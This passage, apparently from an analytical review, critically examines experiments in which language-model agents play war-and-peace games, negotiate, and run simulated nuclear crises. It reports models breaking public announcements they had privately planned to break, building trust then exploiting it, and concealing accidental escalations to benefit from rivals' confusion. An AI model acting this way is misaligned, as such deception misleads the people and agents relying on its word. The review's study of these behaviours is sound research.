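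AI agents might calculate more accurately than students, but that alone would not solve the problem. A strong agent that suspected even a few weak agents of lying would be right to refuse the equal split. A more forgiving rule that offered the strong agent slightly more than it could expect from fighting might prevent more fights in practice, even if it prevented fewer in theory.

A software mediator could at least follow a published rule, as the computer in the laboratory did. A language model that improvises as mediator might follow the rule less reliably if its training has made it less likely to give up on the parties. Mediation would also work only if the agents could not discover each other's strength in some other way. If the Rust agent can scan the server and see that its rival has no administrator rights, the mediator cannot keep that weakness secret.

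## Do language models attack less when they can talk?

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) tested whether talk prevents attacks by having four language models play a repeated game of war and peace with and without messages. War broke out in 65% of games without messages and 42.5% of games with them. But nearly all of these wars began before the agents had read any messages.

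### A game that ends at the first attack

In each period of the game, two agents simultaneously choose whether to attack or do nothing. The game ends if either attacks, or after ten periods if neither does, but the agents don't know how many periods there will be. The prompt ranks the outcomes without assigning them numerical values.

Chupilkin calls this a security dilemma, but the outcomes are ranked as in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where an agent does best by attacking a peaceful opponent. An agent could therefore attack out of greed as easily as out of fear. Because the game repeats, agents have some reason to hold back, since attacking ends any chance of further peaceful periods. The prompt doesn't specify how many peaceful periods one successful attack is worth, so a rational agent could either attack or hold back.

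Chupilkin also ran versions with three agents, with a known end after ten periods, and with public messages. Each model played 20 games of each version. His percentages imply these numbers of wars:

| Model | Basic game | Public messages | Three agents | Known end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19 | 18 | 20 | 20 |
| Gemini | 18 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 15 | 6 | 19 | 20 |
| Sonnet | 0 | 0 | 6 | 20 |
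| **All (of 80)** | **52 (65%)** | **34 (42.5%)** | **65 (81.3%)** | **80 (100%)** |

Almost all of the 22.5-point fall in the average war rate with messages comes from Gemini and GPT-5 Mini. GPT-5 went to war nearly every time with or without messages, and Sonnet's war rate was already zero without them. Chupilkin's standard error of 5.8 points gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11 to 34 points. That interval covers only random variation between runs with these models and prompts, so a different choice of models could easily produce an average outside it.

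Individual attacks fell more than wars did when agents could exchange messages. In the basic game, 79 of 160 agents attacked, compared with 41 of 160 with messages. The share of wars with only one attacker rose from 48% to 79%, which Chupilkin takes as a sign that communication is especially good at preventing mutual first strikes. But this share would rise even if each agent just became less likely to attack. If two agents decide independently, both attack in a third of their wars when each attacks half the time, but in only a ninth when each attacks a fifth of the time.

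A known last period had a larger effect on whether agents went to war than messages did. Even Sonnet, which never attacked in the basic game, went to war in all 20 of its games with a known last period. In 60 of the 80 such games across all models, war started immediately. Agents reasoned that they had nothing to lose by attacking in the last period, so they could not rely on peace in the period before it, and so on back to the first. Chupilkin didn't combine messages with a known last period, so we don't know whether talking would help when both agents know when their dealings will end.

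### Peace before the first message arrived

In the version with messages, each agent submits its action and message together. The message goes into a public log, which both agents see from the next period on, so they choose their first actions before reading any messages.

In the basic game, 51 of the 52 wars began in the first period, as did 33 of the 34 in the game with messages. The entire drop of 18 wars therefore came from the first period. Games that got past the first period nearly always stayed peaceful even without messages, so there were almost no later wars for messages to prevent. War broke out later in one of the 29 remaining games without messages and one of the 47 with them.

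Something about this version must have made the agents more peaceful before they had talked. They may have expected to talk later, which would give them more reason to keep the game going. Or the mention of a public channel may have made the situation sound more cooperative. The paper's appendix prints only the prompt for the basic game, so readers can't compare the wording of the two versions. The basic prompt also asks for a message, which the other agent never sees, so writing a message can't by itself explain the difference.

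Chupilkin argues that messages helped the agents build trust and agree on informal rules. For example, GPT-5 agents proposed that anyone planning to attack should announce it one period ahead. Sonnet agents congratulated each other on "eight periods of outstanding cooperation". But Sonnet agents also kept the peace in every game played without messages, so their friendly messages may have resulted from the peace rather than caused it.

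One of Chupilkin's examples seems to conflict with this timing. He describes a GPT-5 agent that met a cooperative proposal by announcing that it was attacking, which sounds like a reply. If some agents could read messages before acting in the same period, what they read might explain the drop. Chupilkin plans to release his code, which should show whether they could.

Another experiment could separate the explanations by comparing three groups of agents. One group would get real messages before their first move, one would get messages from unrelated games, and one would be told about a channel that never delivered anything. If all three groups attacked at the same low rate, the content of the messages would not matter.

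### Reading messages before acting

Other experiments do let agents read messages before they choose, but the choice is whether to cooperate, not whether to attack. Some of these experiments found very large effects. In a pilot for *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), four different models played a stag hunt together, and cooperation rose from 0% without messages to 96.7% when each could send a single word. In theory, talk should work best in a stag hunt.

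In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), groups of identical models cooperated 59% of the time without messages, 70% with only private messages, and 92% with public messages. Gemini cooperated less with private messages (31.5%) than with none (55.5%), but public messages brought it close to full cooperation. The paper's explanation is that private messages lead to side deals nobody can enforce, whereas public ones create norms that the group follows. If so, agents on a shared server should negotiate in a log that everyone can read. Qwen, however, cooperated only 62% of the time even with every channel open, and lied while it defected.

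Talking can also help a lot and still leave frequent failures. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) covers pairs of agents that draw on a limited supply. When their interests competed, silent agents kept their requests within the supply in only 21.8% of rounds, compared with 69.5% for agents that could hold a conversation first.

Discussion had a smaller effect in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025), where models played the game Port of Mars. Groups survived 81% of the time if they held a meeting every round and 71% if they didn't. Players contributed more to the shared system when they could meet, but meetings did less to stop them from playing harmful "dirty cards", and had no statistically significant effect on how the most selfish players used them. They rarely discussed these cards. Agents that negotiate over who may deploy a program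 could similarly fail to mention the kill scripts they have running.

Messages may also help for reasons that have little to do with trust. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) ran 19,200 ten-round games between small open models, with and without one-sentence messages. Mutual cooperation was 26 to 30 percentage points higher with messages, depending on the game. The models also changed their action between rounds much less often, 18.9% of the time with messages compared with 63.8% without.

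Without messages, much of their play made little sense. About nine in ten Qwen agents switched between cooperating and defecting at every opportunity, even in Harmony, a game where cooperating is better whatever the other player does. Agents that alternate in Harmony are not defecting out of fear, so a message cannot help by reassuring them. Some of the added cooperation therefore probably came from messages making erratic models more consistent, which is less relevant to more capable agents.

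The content of the messages mattered somewhat. Lorè and colleagues found a pattern in the internal activity of Qwen and Falcon that distinguished messages about mutual benefit from self-interested ones. When they removed this pattern while the models were choosing in a Prisoner's Dilemma, the models switched more often.

### Signals made of numbers

Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Start Talking*, tested whether agents could influence each other without words. They ran 26,880 games with GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3. The games were the Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt, Harmony and Snowdrift, which has the same ranking of outcomes as Chicken. The prompt told each agent to be either cooperative or selfish.

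Buscemi and colleagues had some pairs of agents send no messages, let some write in English, and let others send only ten numbers with no agreed meaning. As controls, they asked some agents for random numbers without mentioning communication, and gave others numbers from a random number generator. Both agents saw the messages before choosing.

The effects on cooperation differed in size and direction. These are some of the results from games with a single round:

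| Pair | Game | Cooperation | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, both selfish | Prisoner's Dilemma | 14% with words | 0% in silence |
| GPT-4o, one selfish | Prisoner's Dilemma | 34% with number signals | 49% in silence |
| GPT-4o, one selfish | Stag hunt | 35% with words or number signals | 52% in silence |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, both selfish | Stag hunt | 59% with number signals | 4% with words |
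| DeepSeek-V3, both selfish | Prisoner's Dilemma | 33% with words | 74% in all other conditions |
| Mistral Large, both cooperative | Prisoner's Dilemma | 59% with computer noise | 95% in all other conditions |

Selfish GPT-4o agents cooperated slightly more in the Prisoner's Dilemma when they could exchange words, although in theory talk should help least there. In the stag hunt, where talk should help, words made mixed pairs less cooperative. Longer games didn't produce a consistent pattern either. After ten rounds, selfish DeepSeek agents cooperated in 18% of Prisoner's Dilemmas when their messages were words and 96% when they were numbers. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated more with any kind of message than with none, and random noise tended to increase its cooperation most.

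Part of this may come from the instructions. The request for a message, in words or signals, includes a reminder to stay in character, which silent agents don't get. A selfish agent that has just been told this twice may behave more selfishly whatever the messages contain. The reminder can't explain why selfish Claude agents behaved so differently with words than with numbers, since both groups got it.

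In single-round games, Buscemi and colleagues tested whether an agent's choice depended on the number it received most often. They found a significant relationship in 21 of 60 tests when agents had made the numbers as signals, in 23 of 57 when agents had made them without any mention of communication, and in none of 53 when the numbers were computer noise. Agents therefore reacted to patterns in each other's numbers whether or not the sender meant to communicate.

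An agent can react to a number without learning what the sender will do. The messages often repeated a payoff from the game. In 18 of 50 stag hunts between a cooperative and a selfish GPT-4o agent, the cooperative agent sent a row of 4s, its reward if both cooperated, and the selfish agent sent a row of 3s. The cooperative agent then cooperated in nine of these games and defected in nine, so its 4s did not predict its choice.

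The Mistral result is a second reason for caution about Chupilkin's experiment. Computer noise sharply reduced cooperation between cooperative Mistral agents, so having a channel can evidently change what models do even when nothing meaningful passes through it.

### Do agents do what they announce?

An agent that hears "I will hold back" needs to know how often such statements come true. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues gave nine models a list of public announcements, including one in the model's own name, and asked each model to choose an action. The models departed from the announcements made in their names in 56.6% of cases. They hadn't written these announcements, so the result may show only that models ignore promises someone else made for them.

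In a follow-up, *When Agents Lie* (2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues let agents write their own announcements. Groups of five agents running on GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick or Claude Opus 4.6 played six games for ten rounds. In each round, an agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement, then acted. The share of announcements that agents broke ranged from 0% for Claude in one game to 98.6% for Llama in another. In the games with the most broken announcements, agents had already planned over 90% of the breaks in private.

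Agents can break their word without harming anyone. In a game where diners split a restaurant bill, Llama agents announced they would order expensive meals and then nearly always ordered cheap ones, which left the whole group better off. GPT-5.2 agents broke their word about as often, but they did so by ordering expensive meals, and they did worse.

Experience sometimes made agents more honest. In the same restaurant game, every Claude agent acted against its announcement in the first round, but only 6% did in the second. This improvement is little help in a dispute that one attack can end. In mixed groups, some models treated announcements as binding and others treated them as non-binding. The resulting gaps in payoff appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. The experiment had no version without announcements, so we can't tell whether the groups would have done better without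 them.

### Information in offers

The numbers in an offer can carry more information than promises do, because the other side can accept the offer and hold the sender to it. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in a negotiation between a buyer and a seller. The buyer knows whether demand for the product is high (80 units on average) or low (40), while the seller considers both equally likely. They take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds, and both get nothing if they fail to agree.

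A high-demand buyer wants the seller to think demand is low, because it could then keep more of its profit. A low-demand buyer wants to prove that demand really is low, and can do so by ordering few units. The small order is a costly signal because a high-demand buyer that copied it would lose sales.

Liang and Xu classified the reasoning behind each turn. In the average negotiation, low-demand buyers tried to signal their type in 64.7% of turns, compared with 21.9% for high-demand buyers. High-demand buyers tried to pass as low-demand ones in 13.8% of turns, while only 1.3% of low-demand buyers' turns were classified as such mimicry. Both differences are in the direction that theory predicts. But high-demand buyers mimicked least when they were impatient, which is when they should mimic most according to the theory, so they seem able to use mimicry but not to judge when it is most useful.

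The agents agreed in 98.9% of the main negotiations, but took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 for rational players. In the theoretical solution, a seller that goes first makes an offer that only a high-demand buyer accepts, so the buyer's answer reveals its type. The models usually proposed about 60 units instead, halfway between the two levels of demand. Liang and Xu had told the agents that each round of delay reduced the value of a deal. After this reduction, the agents achieved 66% of the possible value, compared with 96% in the theoretical solution.

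When Liang and Xu removed all words and left only numerical offers, agreement fell slightly, to 96.4%, and negotiations took 3.15 rounds. Most of the useful information was apparently in the offers. For the Rust agent and the Go agent, a specific proposal such as "you take this program and I take the next" may therefore achieve more than a long explanation of why each should win. But the buyer and seller could not attack each other, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have made offers if force had been an option.

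### Have the models just learned the textbook?

In *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, the Cooperative AI Foundation doubts that experiments like these can tell us how advanced agents will behave. The classic games probably appear in the models' training data, small changes in framing can alter the results, and current models do not pursue goals very consistently. A model that cooperates because it is bad at pursuing its own interests could give false reassurance. Models may also behave differently if they recognise that they are being tested.

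Several results support this objection. One of Chupilkin's Gemini agents announced that it would "use backward induction", the textbook method for games with a known end. A model trained on game theory textbooks may reproduce their predictions without being the kind of agent the theory describes. The Qwen agents that alternated in Harmony have the opposite problem, since they failed to pursue even an obvious goal.

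The experimenters have partial answers. Lorè and colleagues left the usual names of the games out of their prompts, although a model could still recognise the games from their payoffs. Liang and Xu say they tested whether models could act sensibly once they knew the rules, not whether they could discover them. Chupilkin replies that nobody can test every possible prompt, so it is enough for results to be stable within one design. He points out that no model had more wars with messages than without. But he didn't vary the wording, and adding messages was itself a change to the prompt. His more modest claim, that such games are useful for generating hypotheses but do not predict how states behave, is easier to defend.

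The Foundation would rather measure separate properties of agents, such as whether they keep promises when doing so is against their interests, and then test predictions based on those properties in simulated disputes. This would be more informative than another count of cooperative moves. However, it works best if an agent's properties carry over from one situation to another, and promise-keeping may not. In *When Agents Lie*, Claude Opus 4.6 never broke its word in one game and broke it 61.9% of the time in another.

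## Do signals calm a simulated crisis between language models?

Whether a model keeps its word matters even more in a crisis, where believing a false promise can be disastrous. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, the models announced what they would do and then chose an action. The announcements rarely calmed the crisis, but the rules made that unlikely. A model could read its rival's announcement only after both had acted, and a model that held back while its rival pushed forward lost ground.

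### How each turn worked

Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran simulated crises between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One state, Alpha, had more nuclear weapons, and the other, Beta, had the larger army. The scenarios ranged from a race for rare minerals to fear of a first strike.

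Every turn had three phases:

1. **Reflection.** The model assessed the situation, its rival's credibility and its own ability to read others.
2. **Forecast.** It predicted the rival's next action and stated its confidence.
3. **Decision.** It chose a public *signal*, which declared what it was about to do, and a private *action*, which could be different. It could also threaten to respond if the rival took a certain step.

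The models chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the rival's capital. They saw only verbal descriptions, but Payne gave each option a score. The scores include −15 for proposing a ceasefire, 0 for returning all forces to their pre-crisis positions, 40 for large military exercises, 80 for a full-scale conventional assault, 450 for a limited nuclear strike and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war.

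Neither model saw the other's signal until both had acted, so a promise of restraint could not reassure the rival on that turn. When the rival read the promise, it could also see whether the sender had kept it. Signals could still affect later turns by building a reputation. Payne showed each model its rival's last five signals, each beside the rival's action that turn, and kept showing serious betrayals for longer.

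### How often did actions match signals?

| Model | Action matched signal | Action went further | Action stopped short |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% |

Claude usually matched its signals at low levels of escalation but went further than them at higher levels. When its action scored below 200, it matched the signal 84% of the time. It went further than the signal in 70% of actions scoring between 200 and 500, and in 60% of those above 500. In one game, Claude announced that it would move tactical nuclear weapons forward (175), then threatened the rival's major cities (850). Payne thinks Claude deliberately built trust when little was at stake and exploited it later.

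Payne's way of counting matches probably exaggerates this pattern. An action matches a signal if their scores are within 50 points, so a model that announces military exercises (40) and then launches a full-scale assault (80) counts as having kept its word. Between 175 and 950, neighbouring options are 75 to 150 points apart, so an action one step away from the signal counts as a mismatch. If Payne used the same margin at every level, models would look more honest at low levels even if they weren't.

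He also grouped the turns by what Claude did rather than by what it had announced. A group of extreme actions will tend to include many that went beyond their signals. A rival would instead need to know how often Claude exceeds a signal of a given level.

### What deadlines changed

Nine games had no deadline apart from a limit of 40 turns, and twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, but won six of eight when there was one. Its average action rose from 78 to 200, while Claude's and Gemini's barely changed.

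In one game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 announced a nuclear threat (350) on turn 18 but launched only a conventional assault (80). On turn 19 it announced a campaign of several nuclear strikes (725) and chose that action, but an accident in the simulation turned it into all-out nuclear war. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack because GPT-5.2 often did less than it announced.

Payne describes this as GPT-5.2 exploiting its reputation for restraint. But GPT-5.2's last signal was honest, and Gemini could not read it before choosing. If Gemini had seen the signal in time, it might have responded differently or dismissed it as another bluff.

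Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios containing them, which also involved threats such as a coup or an imminent nuclear attack. Those threats could make a model more aggressive even without a deadline. But in Chupilkin's games, a known end also led to war every time, so deadlines are a plausible cause.

### Did threats work?

The models made 285 explicit conditional threats, and the rival de-escalated on the next turn after 27% of them. GPT-5.2, which often failed to follow through, made 241 of these threats, so the overall rate mostly reflects its results. Claude made 34 and followed through more often, but its rival de-escalated at almost the same rate (29%).

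Payne concludes that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance, but the 73% figure can't show this because it combines rivals that escalated with rivals that carried on as before. He also doesn't report how often rivals de-escalated when nobody had threatened them. If that rate was 15%, for example, threats made de-escalation more likely, but if it was 40%, they made it less likely.

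Rivals de-escalated even less often after more extreme actions. When an action scored 450 or more, they did so 14% of the time by one of Payne's counts and 18% by another.

### Can credible threats speed up a war?

Deterrence theory suggests that two sides who believe each other's threats will both hold back. Payne argues that high credibility sometimes had the opposite effect, using the three games in which a model played itself:

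| Players | Credibility on both sides | First nuclear step | Length of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and Claude | High | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | High | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
| Gemini and Gemini | Low | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

This could happen because a state that firmly believes its rival will attack gains little by waiting. In the Claude game, one side noted that its opponent was highly credible and kept escalating, so it expected heavier strikes. It thought it would lose a conventional war, and turned to nuclear signalling instead.

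But only the Claude game supports the claim. The two copies of GPT-5.2 were also highly credible, and neither went beyond saying that nuclear weapons were under consideration (125). The Gemini game, where credibility was low, reached its first nuclear step fastest. The Claude and GPT-5.2 games also used different scenarios.

Payne has better evidence that signalling restraint does not protect an agent, even when others believe the signal. In games without deadlines, GPT-5.2 reliably signalled restraint and showed it, and its opponents concluded that they could safely escalate. Jervis expected aggressors to respond to conciliation in this way.

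### Accidents that nobody admitted

When a model chose an action that scored 125 or more, the simulation had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps higher. Only that model had the information that the change was an accident. These accidents happened on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games.

An honest message could have been especially useful here. The prompts invited models to consider revealing their accidents, but no model ever told its rival that an escalation was unintended. Some planned to benefit from the confusion. After one accident, Gemini reasoned that its rival now thought it more reckless than it was, and decided to use this to secure its gains.

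Rivals treated the accidents as deliberate. Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain what others do by their character instead of their circumstances. But when Claude went further than it had announced, rivals were usually right to assume this was deliberate. At most 15% of nuclear-level actions were accidents, while 60–70% of Claude's actions above 200 went further than announced, so accidents can explain at most about a quarter of those cases. A rival would have had good reason to doubt Claude if it had claimed an accident, though Claude could have made the claim more believable by stepping back down on the next turn.

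A LessWrong post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, questions the accident rule because accidents in the simulation could only make an action more severe, whereas a real malfunction might also stop an attack. The rule produced two of the tournament's three cases of all-out nuclear war. In both, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action. In the third, Gemini chose all-out war deliberately.

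### What does the 95% figure count?

Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported that the models used nuclear weapons in 95% of games. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* put tactical nuclear use at about 75%.

Payne's paper gives 95% both for games in which both sides made nuclear signals and for games with tactical nuclear use. Both can be true, with each figure describing 20 of the 21 games. But he counts every action that scores 450 or more as nuclear use, including two that only threaten a strategic strike (850 and 950). Claude's highest action was exactly 850 in 10 of its 14 games. The safest reading is that in 20 of 21 games, at least one side carried out a nuclear strike or made a threat that Payne ranks above a tactical strike.

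The share of games that include a nuclear choice also makes the models seem more willing to choose a nuclear option on any given turn than they were. Games lasted about 16 turns on average, so if each player independently had a 10% chance of choosing a nuclear option on every turn, 97% of games would include at least one such choice.

### Did the rules leave anything to agree on?

No model chose any of the eight options for concession or withdrawal, even when it was losing. Models returned their forces to pre-crisis positions 45 times, about 7% of all choices, but Payne classes this as restoring the status quo rather than conceding. He suggests that training may make escalation easier to learn than capitulation, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation, but the rules of the game are a simpler explanation.

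On each turn, the side with the higher-scoring action gained territory in proportion to the difference in scores. If the rival launched a full-scale assault (80), a state that returned its forces to their starting positions (0) lost territory based on a difference of 80. A state that proposed a ceasefire (−15) lost more, because the difference was 95. The rules included no way for the rival to accept the ceasefire and no way to enforce it.

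A side won outright if it gained a big enough lead in territory. Otherwise, the side ahead at the end won. Fighting wore down both armies, but only territory decided the winner. A model that aimed only to win had nothing to gain from a compromise, so there was no bargaining range. The rules did not force models to play only to win, however. The two copies of GPT-5.2 stayed below nuclear use for 40 turns, even though one was slowly losing territory.

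The prompts also discouraged compromise. One included a warning that backing down would make allies defect, another ruled out any partial victory, and a third included the line "success requires decisive nuclear action". Beta's profile described its leader as unpredictable, cunning and prone to dramatic gestures, while Alpha's leader worried about looking weak. Gemini later described its unpredictability as a strategic asset, but so did Claude when it played Beta.

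Payne replies that each model played both states and kept its own style, so the profiles did not determine how it behaved. This is good evidence that the models differ. But he didn't test a version without the profiles and scenarios, so they could still have made all the models more aggressive. He also notes that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every finding and that newer models may behave differently.

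In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, describe a small test that suggests escalation comes from the players' goals. They let AI players set their own aims and write their own moves in a simulated border dispute between nuclear powers. The players avoided war, even after one side was given new tactical nuclear weapons. When the analysts told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, nuclear strikes followed. They ran each version only a few times, and their game differed from Payne's in both its goals and its free-form moves, so they don't claim to know which difference mattered.

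Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the training data instead. Published work on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than how to accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, and express their doubts in private, where models can't learn from them. This could explain why models produce so many arguments for escalating, but not why League and Dawson's players used those arguments only after they received a goal. Both explanations could be partly right, since a goal may determine which parts of its training a model draws on.

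### Earlier simulations and simple remedies

Concern about escalation by language models goes back to *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). In each run, one of five models controlled eight nations for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, are now old. All five initially escalated to some extent, with no predictable pattern. But peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out.

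Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, asked whether ordinary users could reduce this escalation. They ran each version of the simulation's neutral scenario ten times with a small model, Mistral-7B. Some versions lowered the *temperature*, which controls how random a model's output is, and others added fewer than 50 words to the prompt.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
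|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Summary of research on escalation | About 5.9 | 8% |
| Private reflection on balancing goals and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Private reflection on how to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

The effect of temperature suggests that some of the escalation came from occasional random choices rather than a settled plan. Such choices can raise the score sharply, because one nuclear attack adds 60 points and a peaceful act subtracts only 2. Escalation still grew over the 14 days in the best versions, but the final day's score was about 40% lower than in the unchanged version.

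Payne's models also reflected before every action, yet they escalated. The difference may lie in what the models were asked to reflect on. Payne asked his to judge their rival's credibility and forecast its next move, whereas the most successful prompt in the Mistral study was an instruction to think about de-escalation, which is close to an instruction to de-escalate.

Elbaum and Panter gave all eight nations the same prompt and did not measure whether any nation achieved its goals. If only one side had received the prompt, its rivals might have exploited its restraint, as GPT-5.2's rivals did.

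### Newer models, and a chance to make peace

More recent studies confirm that wording and chance affect the results. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put single questions to eight models, with no opponent. In crisis scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. When the researchers asked the same question five times, a model gave the same answer every time on only 43% of prompts. Payne mostly ran each combination of models and scenario once, so individual games could turn out quite differently if rerun.

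*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute over Greenland and found that framing the scenario around coercion raised the rate of escalation from 10.7% to 28.6%. The language of the prompt can also matter. Jensen and colleagues cite *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) as finding that some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese.

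None of these studies repeats Payne's tournament with newer models. The closest test of real negotiation is *Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026), in which 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, played 54 matches of a strategy game. Each side tries to destroy the other's base with tanks or a nuclear bomb. Players can send a free message every turn, propose a three-turn ceasefire, offer peace or issue an ultimatum. The models made many proposals but accepted very few, and only one match ended in peace.

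The scoring gave the models little reason to accept peace. A win is worth 3 points, peace is worth 1 to each side, and a loss or mutual destruction is worth nothing. A player with an even chance of winning or losing can expect 1.5 points from fighting on. Peace is better only for a player whose chance of winning is below one-third. If both players agree about the odds, peace can be better for both only when the chance of mutual destruction is above one-third.

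Fighting is wasteful in Fearon's model, but in Ricci's game a decisive fight creates 3 points and peace creates only 2. The refusals therefore don't show that the models are bad at making peace. The prompt also described peace only as a way to force a draw.

### Did the signals inform, deceive or provoke?

The clearest effect of signals in Payne's games was to inform rivals about each other. Rivals compared each other's signals with their actions, formed mostly accurate views, and used those views to decide how far they could push. This made the games more predictable but not more peaceful, because much of what a rival learned was whether it could get away with escalating.

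Signals also misled rivals, mainly through the expectations they created. Claude usually kept its word at low levels of escalation, which left rivals unprepared when it went further. In the Greenland simulation, however, one model reached the highest recorded escalation with few detected lies, so aggression doesn't depend on deception.

We don't know whether signals provoked anyone, because every game in the tournament included them. A fair test would compare games with and without signals, and deliver the signals before the models act, as Lorè and colleagues did in games they presented as diplomacy between nations. It would also need a ceasefire that both sides could accept and rely on, and that left each better off than fighting.

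## What terms can agents agree on, and who benefits?

Two agents that can talk and would both be worse off fighting still have to choose one of the agreements they would both accept. If the odds are even and fighting reduces each agent's payoff by 0.1, any split that gives agent A a share between 0.4 and 0.6 is better for both than fighting. Both 0.5 and 0.58 are in this bargaining range, but that gives neither agent a reason to accept the one that is better for its rival.

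### Two rules for a fair split

Suppose the Rust agent and the Go agent share a machine for ten hours. A Rust job takes half an hour and a Go job takes an hour. Each agent has ten jobs, and each finished job is worth 1 to it. If they fight, neither finishes anything.

With Rust jobs listed first, the possible outcomes fill the area with corners at (0, 0), (0, 10), (10, 5) and (10, 0), and the disagreement outcome is (0, 0). Sensible agents would not leave the machine idle, so they would choose an outcome on the line from (0, 10) to (10, 5), but they still have to pick which one.

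In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed that bargainers should maximise the product of their gains over the disagreement outcome. If the Rust agent finishes x jobs, the Go agent has time for 10 − x/2, so the product is x(10 − x/2). The product is largest when x is 10, so the **Nash solution** is (10, 5).

In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a different rule, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get from any agreement and makes that fraction as large as possible. Here each agent could finish at most ten jobs, so equal fractions mean equal numbers of jobs, and x must equal 10 − x/2. The **Kalai-Smorodinsky solution** is therefore about (6.7, 6.7), or two-thirds of each agent's maximum.

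There is a good argument for each rule. Suppose the Rust agent had started with 20 jobs, so that both rules gave (10, 5), and its principal then cancelled ten jobs that the machine was never going to run. Under Nash's rule the split stays the same, and the Rust agent can argue that losing options nobody would have used is no reason to cut its share. Under the other rule its share falls to 6.7 jobs, and the Go agent can argue that this is fair, because otherwise the Rust agent would finish all its jobs while the Go agent finished half.

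If the Rust agent insists on ten jobs and the Go agent on 6.7, they need about 11.7 hours but have only ten. Both may end up with nothing, even though each believes it asked only for what was fair. More honesty would not help, since neither is hiding anything. They could have avoided the clash by choosing a rule before they knew whom it would favour, or they could at least limit the damage when their demands conflict.

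### What decides the terms in practice?

The terms language models agree on seem to depend less on principle than on the first number proposed. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two agents negotiate the sale of a car. The contract had ten terms, including price and colour, and each agent's preferences were drawn at random. The final price depended strongly on the first price proposed, but only weakly on how much either agent cared about price. An agent might therefore do well against such models by opening with an extreme offer.

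Some agents also received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. They referred to it correctly in their reasoning but mostly failed to benefit from it. When only the seller had the list, the buyer's average score rose from 0.65 to 0.72, on a scale where 0 is the walk-away point and 1 is the ideal deal. The seller's own score fell from 0.45 to 0.40, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Sellers often gave up the car model they wanted without getting a higher price in return.

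Cosentino and colleagues then required agents to name something to give and something to ask for before every offer. The offers looked more like trades, but the final deals were no more efficient. So two agents that state their aims may clear up a misunderstanding and still miss the deal that would suit them both best.

### What forms can a settlement take?

The two agents can divide machine hours, but not a program that has to be in one language. They have other options:

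| Form | Example | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Division | Each agent gets some of the machine's hours | A prize that the agents can split |
| Taking turns | Rust runs this month and Go the next | Trust that the first agent will hand over |
| Side payment | Rust stays, and the Go agent gets extra computing time | Something the winner is free to give away |
| Lottery | A coin toss picks the language | A loser that accepts the result |
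| Contest | The version that does better on a test stays | Rules that both sides accept |
| Compromise between values | A plan serves part of each agent's aim | Aims that allow partial success |
| Referral | A human or another third party decides | A decision-maker whom both sides accept |

A compromise between values can be much better for both agents than a lottery. Suppose one agent wants timber from a forest and another wants to protect its rare species. If 90% of the species live in 30% of the forest, the agents can agree to clear the rest. The first gets 70% of the timber and the second saves 90% of the species, while a coin toss for the whole forest would give each of them 50% on average. Neither has to persuade the other that its aim is wrong. But the plan fails if the second agent objects to felling any tree, and even agents that like the plan may disagree about where to draw the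 boundary.

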